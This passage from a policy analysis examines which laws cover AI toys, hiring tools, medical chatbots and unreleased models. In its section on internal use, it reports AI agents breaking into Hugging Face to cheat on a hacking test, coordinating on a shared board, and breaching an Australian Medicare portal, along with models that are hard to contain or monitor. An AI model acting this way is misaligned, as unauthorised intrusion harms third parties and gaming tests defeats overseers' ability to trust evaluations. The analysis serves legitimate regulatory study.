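No regulator took part in any of these steps. OpenAI, as the supplier, enforced its contract within days, providing the protection people might expect from a toy-safety law. But it acted only after outsiders had bought the bear and published what it said. The public also had no way to learn what FoloToy had to prove before it regained access, or whether anyone at OpenAI had tested the bear again.

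### Which law covers a talking toy?

If a British child had owned Kumma, the bear, the Online Safety Act would probably not have applied. Kumma talked to one user and did not share the conversation with others. Its speech might count as audio, but its explanation of bondage is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of pornography, which covers material made mainly for sexual arousal.

Product law looks more promising because a toy bear is plainly a product. The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks that products present, and it defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Ministers could probably use it to make a toymaker test what its bear tells children, but the Act itself doesn't require such tests. Existing British toy rules focus mainly on hazards such as choking, fire and toxic chemicals.

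The definition excludes a phone app that offers the same conversation through a cartoon bear. A model running in a data centre isn't a tangible item either, so a duty would have to fall on the toymaker, with the model treated at most as part of the toy. One UK law therefore depends on whether a service lets users share content or search, and another on whether a product is tangible, although a child's risk from the conversation depends on neither.

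California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, uses a trigger closer to the risk. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law took effect in January 2026, too late to cover the original Kumma. It exempts customer-service bots and some video-game characters. It also exempts voice assistants in stand-alone speakers, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. A toy bear that a child treats as a friend would probably not qualify for the speaker exemption.

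The duties fall on the operator, whom the law defines as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For these users, operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly encouraging sexual conduct. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

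On the most natural reading, FoloToy is the operator of the bear, Kumma, and OpenAI is its supplier, because OpenAI provides a model to FoloToy, which makes the platform available to the child. OpenAI would be an operator only where it offers a companion chatbot to users itself, as it arguably does with ChatGPT. A plaintiff could argue that a supplier also makes the bear's conversation available, because the bear can't speak without the supplier's model, but that argument stretches the wording.

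| Law | Toy bear | Same conversation in a phone app | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, December 2026 | Outside, unless it searches or shares | Outside, unless it searches or shares | Outside, unless its own service qualifies |
| UK product Act of 2025 | The maker, once ministers write the rules | Outside | Probably outside |
| California's SB 243 | The maker, if the bear is a companion | The app company, if the app is a companion | Probably outside, unless it offers a companion itself |

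The homework app is a borderline case in California. It remembers a child's mistakes and talks like a person, but its purpose is schoolwork. If a court treated it as a companion, the duty to prevent self-harm content might cover an extreme diet, depending on how broadly the court read "self-harm".

### The app company or its supplier

One argument for putting duties on the app company or toymaker is that it knows who its product is for. FoloToy knew it was selling a bear to children, while GPT-4o was also answering adults, presumably including nurses and novelists with good reasons to ask about drugs or sex. If the supplier made the model treat everyone like a five-year-old, it would be much less useful to most of its customers. The company selling the product can also change how it behaves without changing the model's weights. Rei-Anderson lists the system prompt, hidden settings, usage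 limits and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. For example, a toymaker could end every conversation after fifteen minutes, which would reduce, but not solve, the problem of safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on.

However, a toymaker may be small, foreign or short-lived, and it can't repair the model. If GPT-4o's safeguards weaken in long conversations, every product that uses GPT-4o has the problem. Hundreds of app companies would have to find it separately, while OpenAI can correct it once. OpenAI can also see its customers' requests, which normally include the system prompt, and a prompt that tells the model to be a cuddly bear is a fair sign that the users are children. It can also cut off a company that a British or Californian official would struggle to reach.

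Ending access is a crude power because it stops every conversation, good and bad, and leaves parents with a toy that can't talk. A toy maker that loses one supplier can move to another, or download an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. Suppliers also profit from the customers they would be policing. A law that relied on suppliers' discretion would make children's safety depend on contract terms that suppliers write and can change.

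Under the definition of mismatch used for AI rules, a duty on either company could fit, since each can see part of the problem and change something about it. The app company is the better main target when the harm depends on the audience, because it chooses the audience and can test the finished product before selling it. The consumer group did this kind of testing on a few toys. A duty on the app company would have applied to Kumma whichever model it used.

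A smaller duty on the supplier would address problems the app company can't fix. It could require the supplier to ask customers whether their product is for children, tell them about known faults such as weakening safeguards, and act on credible reports by a deadline. The supplier could do all this without reading every conversation. The duty would be harder to justify for a supplier with few staff, so the law might apply it only to suppliers with more than a certain number of customers.

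The tutoring specialist is the supplier in the homework chain, and it could retrain the model or cut off the homework company. The original developer could do neither, because the specialist has its own copy of the model.

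## Do rules on medical and hiring AI reach the party that shapes its behaviour?

An employer that screens job applicants with AI usually rents the software from a vendor, which trains and maintains the model. New York City's law on such software puts duties on employers and employment agencies but not on vendors, even though the vendor determines how the model scores people. Medical-device law and the EU's high-risk rules depend instead on what a product is meant to do. They can reach a vendor that sells a tool for a sensitive purpose, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that people use for the same thing.

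### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law leaves out vendors partly because a city can regulate local employers but not software developers based elsewhere.

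The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a firm gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions and two other factors 30 per cent each. If the firm cuts the score to 30 per cent and raises one of the other factors to 40, the law normally stops applying, although the software still scores every applicant in the same way.

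The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. For software that produces scores, the audit measures the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only people with much higher scores.

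| | Men (100 applicants) | Women (100 applicants) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Score above the employer's cut-off for an interview | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The published audit would show 0.82, while women would be half as likely as men to get an interview. The vendor's model produced the scores and the employer chose the cut-off, so both contributed to the result.

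In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call these cases "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

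Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but the published audits may leave out poor results. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor result has a reason to withhold it, because a rejected applicant could use the figures in a discrimination suit.

The audits can also reveal little about the employer that posts them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain few or none of its own applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits and found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results. A pooled audit is closer to a test of the vendor's product,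 but the vendor has no duty to act on it. Missing data are another problem, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

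Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but an employer could still publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and legally keep using the tool. A minimum ratio would give employers a reason to change their cut-offs, drop a biased tool or press the vendor to correct it. Rules on employers can therefore address part of the problem, even though employers can't retrain the model.

### Suing the vendor

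In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a large vendor of human-resources systems, for discrimination. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Workday replied that federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed in July 2024 that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. Lin reasoned in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview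 are traditional functions of an employer. If employers delegated those functions to Workday's software, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent, even though software rather than a person carried them out.

Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. The law would then attach to the wrong layer, the employer rather than the vendor that designed the tool. Lin found the solution in the word "agent", which Congress had written into the statutes decades before anyone sold AI hiring software.

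In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but Lin treated the use of its recommendation system as one "unified policy", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday's screening of people outside the state. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability. Workday denies the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

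More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company mainly argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

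No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. If the company is right about which applicants the software scored, many of the plaintiffs were rejected for reasons unrelated to AI. An applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether AI played a part, and needs records that Workday and its customers hold to find out.

An employer in New York can avoid Local Law 144 by treating a tool's score as one minor factor in its decisions. In California, the same practice would help the vendor, since an employer that makes its own decisions has delegated less to the vendor. A tool that slightly lowers the chances of every older applicant at hundreds of firms could therefore do considerable harm while leaving both employer and vendor with a defence.

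Federal regulators have also become less likely to bring such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, relying on guidance that it later deleted. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered the commission in April 2025 to stop using disparate-impact theory, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, but they have to find one another and pay for years of litigation.

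### Medical advice from a general chatbot

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that such software is safe and effective. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if the clinicians can check the basis for each recommendation themselves.

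*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that a general chatbot can fall outside these rules because its developer did not design it for medicine. Developers usually tell people not to use general models for clinical decisions, but *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

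*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models would behave like medical devices. In simulations of a clinician using them in a range of scenarios, both models readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, the models did so even when instructed not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

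A hospital or app company that rents a general model and wants to stay outside device law can most easily restrict the model with a system prompt, but the study suggests that a prompt alone may not be enough. The company could add a filter that blocks specific treatment advice, but a filter that is too strict might also block help that someone without medical training needs in an emergency.

Rules based on intended use also treat two sellers of the same model differently. Suppose a start-up rents a general model and sells it as a symptom checker. Because it has declared a medical purpose, it may have to prove the safety of a model it did not train. The model's developer may not have to prove anything, even if its own chatbot gives the same person the same answer with a disclaimer. European device law puts the start-up in a similar position. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large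 Language Models in Medicine* argues that a general model's wide range of abilities conflicts with the requirement that manufacturers define and estimate each risk of their product.

A developer has a weaker defence against medical device regulation when it sells a health product. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. In May 2026 they called it an unregulated medical device and urged the FDA to intervene. The FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support when Weissman's team published its study in March 2025.

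There is still a good reason to regulate by intended use. A library does not become a medical device because a patient reads a textbook there, and a developer can't run a clinical trial for every question someone might ask. The comparison with a library weakens once the developer knows that many people ask its model for diagnoses and the model answers each of them individually.

### Intended purpose in the EU

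The EU AI Act uses a similar idea, "intended purpose", which is the use a provider has in mind for a system, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Screening job applicants is a high-risk purpose, so a vendor that sells screening software in the EU is the provider of a high-risk system and has the main duties to test it and manage its risks. On this point the EU rules reach the vendor, which New York City's law misses.

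These rules don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the completion of technical standards. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

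General-purpose systems are harder to classify because a provider could forbid every high-risk use in its terms of service. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, such a blanket clause wouldn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's documents, marketing or code examples make a high-risk use feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider would have to exclude such uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. A company that forbids hiring decisions in its terms but publishes a sample program for ranking CVs would probably fail that test.

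The draft guidelines would also close a loophole for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. An agent might read CVs, check dates, compare skills and draft rejection letters, and its provider could describe every step as preparatory. Under the guidelines, the exemption would apply only if the agent as a whole qualified.

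### When a user becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves a provider's duties to another company if that company changes what a system is or what it is for. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen:

- a company puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

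The third route requires no technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. (The Act has separate rules for firms that fine-tune general-purpose models.)

The case is less clear when a company gives all its staff the same assistant and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If that were enough to make the company a provider, many ordinary employers would have to meet duties designed for software makers. Schnurr warns against such a low threshold. His concern is reasonable, though his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which sell general-purpose software. An agent creates the opposite difficulty,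 because it might start sorting applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, although nobody chose that purpose.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on the first provider's assessment of the system. A change is likely to qualify if the assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of their videos. The retailer has probably become a provider. If it only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied, it is unclear whether it becomes a provider. Yet a new cut-off can change who gets an interview as much as a new model can.

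When the duties move to a new provider, the first provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The first provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

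That exception could leave the new provider with duties it can't perform. Suppose a school uses the homework app's records of pupils' mistakes to set grades, although the homework company has clearly ruled this out. If that counts as changing the app's purpose, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to document and manage the risks of a model that another firm tuned and a third firm trained, and the homework company could refuse to help. The exception is fair to the company, which should not have to support a use it prohibited. It also gives the school a strong reason not to grade pupils this way, if it knows the rule exists.

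Companies need guidance on these cases before December 2027. The Commission promised separate guidelines on responsibility along the value chain. In late July 2026, Paul Weiss still listed them as expected in the second or third quarter of the year.

### What a company can learn about a rented model

An employer can learn a good deal by testing. It could take 2,000 old CVs, make a second copy of each with only the name or graduation year changed, and compare the scores. At 3,000 tokens per CV and a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the test would use 12 million tokens and cost $60, plus staff time. This weakens the argument in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) that charging by use discourages thorough testing, which the paper gives as a reason not to rely on APIs.

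Such a test can reveal that a model scores older applicants lower, but not why. Engler notes that a company with only API access cannot remove parts of the model or freely alter it to find and correct a fault. The company usually cannot access the training data either. Wright and colleagues found the same limits in New York, where employers and the auditors they hire typically cannot inspect the vendor's training data or how its software works. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least query access to create test data for a system, and some insight into how the system works to judge whether a result is statistically significant.

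The result can also go out of date suddenly. In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its hiring software with a newer version, which changes how accurate the software's predictions are. An employer that tested the old version knows little about the new one unless its contract requires the vendor to announce the change.

Engler proposed that developers who sell models for high-risk uses should have to hand over the model and documents about its data and training. The buyer could then test it without limit and take full responsibility. This would suit a large bank with its own engineers. A retailer with two people in human resources could do nothing with the weights and would still have to rely on its vendor. Every transfer would also create another copy that someone could steal or misuse, and Engler concedes that his proposal would probably make misuse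 slightly worse. For most buyers, notice of model changes, a list of known faults and a test account would be more useful than the weights.

A deployer also knows things that no supplier does. Schnurr describes a hospital that buys four AI systems from different vendors. One rates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the alarm threshold on the ward. When the first vendor updates its system, the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients, but they no longer mean quite what the other two systems were designed to use. The ward alarms may then become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. Each vendor can vouch only for its own product, so the hospital is best placed to notice the problem, but it needs the first vendor to tell it about the update.

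## What do rules tied to a model's release miss?

Many legal duties begin only when a company offers a new AI model to someone else. Before then, its staff test the model and may have it write code or run experiments, and people outside the company may not know it exists. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of an Australian government agency. California's AI law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law.

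### Publishing, selling and using

People use "release" for two different events, and often contrast it with internal use as if the two were one.

| Event | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do | In the homework example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a better version, but not recall copies | The original developer puts its model online |
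| Offering a service | The company that sells access, or its cloud host | Watch for misuse, correct the model, cut off a customer | The tutoring specialist sells access to its tuned copy |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own agents | Change or stop the model at any time | The original developer's engineers use the model before publishing it |

A legislature can easily blur the difference between releasing a model and deploying it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) pointed out that the June 2024 text of California's failed bill SB 1047 used "release" and "deploy" several times and defined neither. Howard proposed that releasing a model should mean giving its weights and code to someone else, free or for money, and that deploying it should mean building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. A company can deploy a model internally as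 well as for customers.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released few major language models, in Howard's sense, but had deployed many, so a law triggered by release would fall mostly on developers of open-weight models. Howard wanted the law to cover only deployment, because weights are a list of numbers that can't do anything until someone runs them.

The law still has to address publication. Whoever runs a published model may be a criminal or live abroad, and cheap fine-tuning can remove its safeguards, so the original developer has to take precautions before publishing the model.

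Howard's argument about internal use has held up better. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down. Howard thought this unnecessary for ordinary training, in which a computer only adjusts numbers, but made an exception for a model connected to outside systems while it trains. He counted that as deployment and saw no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently.

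The legislature rewrote the bill before passing it. The final text would have restricted a developer's own use of a dangerous model as well as its sale, but exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. It would also have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

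### The EU market as a trigger

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Publishing the weights for download, offering an API and running a chatbot on the model all count.

The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model would probably meet that test if its developer used it to screen its own job applicants in Paris, but probably not if engineers only used it to help design its successor. A lawyer could argue, though, that designing the next product is essential to selling it.

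The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Legislators wrote that exception with planned trials in mind, so it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that leaves its test environment without authorization.

Some duties start before a launch, such as the early notice to the Commission for models that will pass 10^25 FLOP. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds others. Signatories run lighter tests at chosen points during development and protect unreleased weights from theft. They also carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, and send the Commission a report on it. Because the full assessment and the report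 depend on a launch, a developer that never sells a model may never have to complete them.

### What California asks about internal use

SB 53, which applies to developers of the most compute-intensive models, defines "deploy", a term SB 1047 left undefined. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. This covers published weights and services, but not internal use or sharing the model with outside firms mainly for testing. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model.

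Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the law firm O'Melveny notes.

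Any frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and state whether it was associated with internal use. But few events qualify. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but an analysis for the California State Assembly describes such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

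### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models broke into Hugging Face to find information that would let them cheat on the test, Fortune (2026) reported. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber-security agency, said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had not released the prototype, and the directorate did not say whether customers could already use Sol. Either way, OpenAI was using both models internally, in its own evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

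KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. People familiar with the investigation said someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the same agents had injured someone, even though it began in an internal test, so the models' release status was not what exempted it. California could close this gap by lowering the harm threshold, but broadening the definition of internal use would not help.

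Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks the state made a mistake. SB 1047 might have required a report, because its incident clause required increased risk rather than actual injury. OpenAI could have argued, however, that stealing the answers to a test did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties. The company has since moved closer to Wiener's position and now wants to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

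### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach happened earlier but became known later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

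The agent involved in the breach lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach occurred during "internal training and evaluation".

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
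| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials learn of it | 92 |

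If Australia had copied SB 53's 15-day deadline and applied it to any break-in by an AI agent, the deadline would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline could not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which were the longest part of the delay. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To speed up discovery, a law would have to make developers look for such incidents as well as report them.

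Australia's own procedures added another nine days. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that government processes designed for malicious hackers did not suit an incident like this. It recommended that the government consider requiring reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins.

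The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber-security incidents. The review also suggested making it a criminal offence if a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Neither idea depends on whether the company has released the model. In November, reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, and the new offence might settle that question.

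### Models that stay inside

A developer may also decide not to release a model at all. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

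SB 53 requires the developer of a model like this to send summaries of its risk assessments to a few officials in confidence. The developer must publish a report only when it deploys the model. In the EU, the developer could argue that the model is still in research and has never reached the market. The public learned of these models because employees talked to a reporter.

When a cautious company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell, it protects its customers, but under rules tied to release it also avoids having to publish what it knows. A less cautious company might keep a model internal partly for that reason. Few would give up sales just to avoid a report, but a company loses less by holding a model back if it can use the model to speed up its own research.

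A model can also be dangerous before launch by its developer's own account. In August OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the company's critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model, which had no customers yet, until the company had stronger security controls.

### The Commission's questions

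The EU has found a way to ask about internal incidents despite the market trigger. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about their heavier duties.

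The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

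The Commission can question both companies, probably because they already offer advanced models in the EU. A provider must keep managing the risks of those models, which gives officials a reason to examine how it runs its tests, even tests of a prototype. The Commission would have much weaker grounds for questioning a laboratory that did the same kind of testing but had never offered a model in the EU.

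The Commission also learns only what companies choose to tell it when it asks them questions, though the Act lets it fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the Commission to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about compute use and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

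### The companies' own checkpoints

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted internal rules that distinguish stages of use more finely than most laws do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. A review before staff use matters because employees and their agents can cause harm with a model that no customer has used. But it would come too late to prevent incidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare, which occurred during training and evaluation. OpenAI has addressed that earlier stage separately, by running its frontier training without live internet access.

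Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During such a pause, a law triggered by release has little to apply to, while internal work on the models can continue.

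Both companies can drop these measures whenever they like. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, California could seek a penalty when the company ignored it. Anthropic could still amend the framework later, and the law gives it some reason to promise less.

### The case against regulating internal use

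Researchers need to run models that nobody has yet shown to be safe. A developer can't find out whether a model can hack without letting it try, often with its safeguards off. A law that required proof of safety before any internal use would prohibit the tests that could provide that proof. A single training project also produces many intermediate versions, and a developer that needed permission to run each one would do less research, including safety research.

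Legislators have tried to address this concern with exemptions, such as those for training and evaluation in SB 1047 and for pre-launch research in EU law. But OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers during those same activities. A duty to report such break-ins would interfere with research much less than a duty to get approval, because it would apply only after a break-in.

Another reason for restraint is that rivals could learn which methods work from a detailed report on an unreleased model, and thieves could learn what to steal. SB 53's confidential summaries reduce that danger, but outsiders can't judge whether the developer was candid in them or whether any official acted on them. The argument for secrecy is weaker after a break-in, because the victim has to know about a flaw to repair it. OpenAI could describe how its agent entered the Medicare portal without revealing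 how it trained the agent.

Verification is the hardest of these problems. An inspector can download a published model or send questions to a service, but can see an internal test only if the developer supplies the records. Even the developer may not know what its records contain. Reviewing a billion runs at one second each would take a person about 32 years, so any search has to be automatic. A regulator would then have to judge whether the developer's search tool was good enough. Victims of an incident can sometimes provide an independent check. Hugging Face caught the agents itself, but Services Australia began to investigate its portal only after OpenAI's email.

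## Do AI-image rules work better when they cover several layers at once?

An AI image can pass through several companies before anyone sees it, so the EU and California have put duties on more than one layer. Suppose a man asks a phone app for a realistic picture of his town hall under floodwater. The app is a wrapper for another company's image model. He saves the picture and posts it as news on a social network, where a neighbour sees it.

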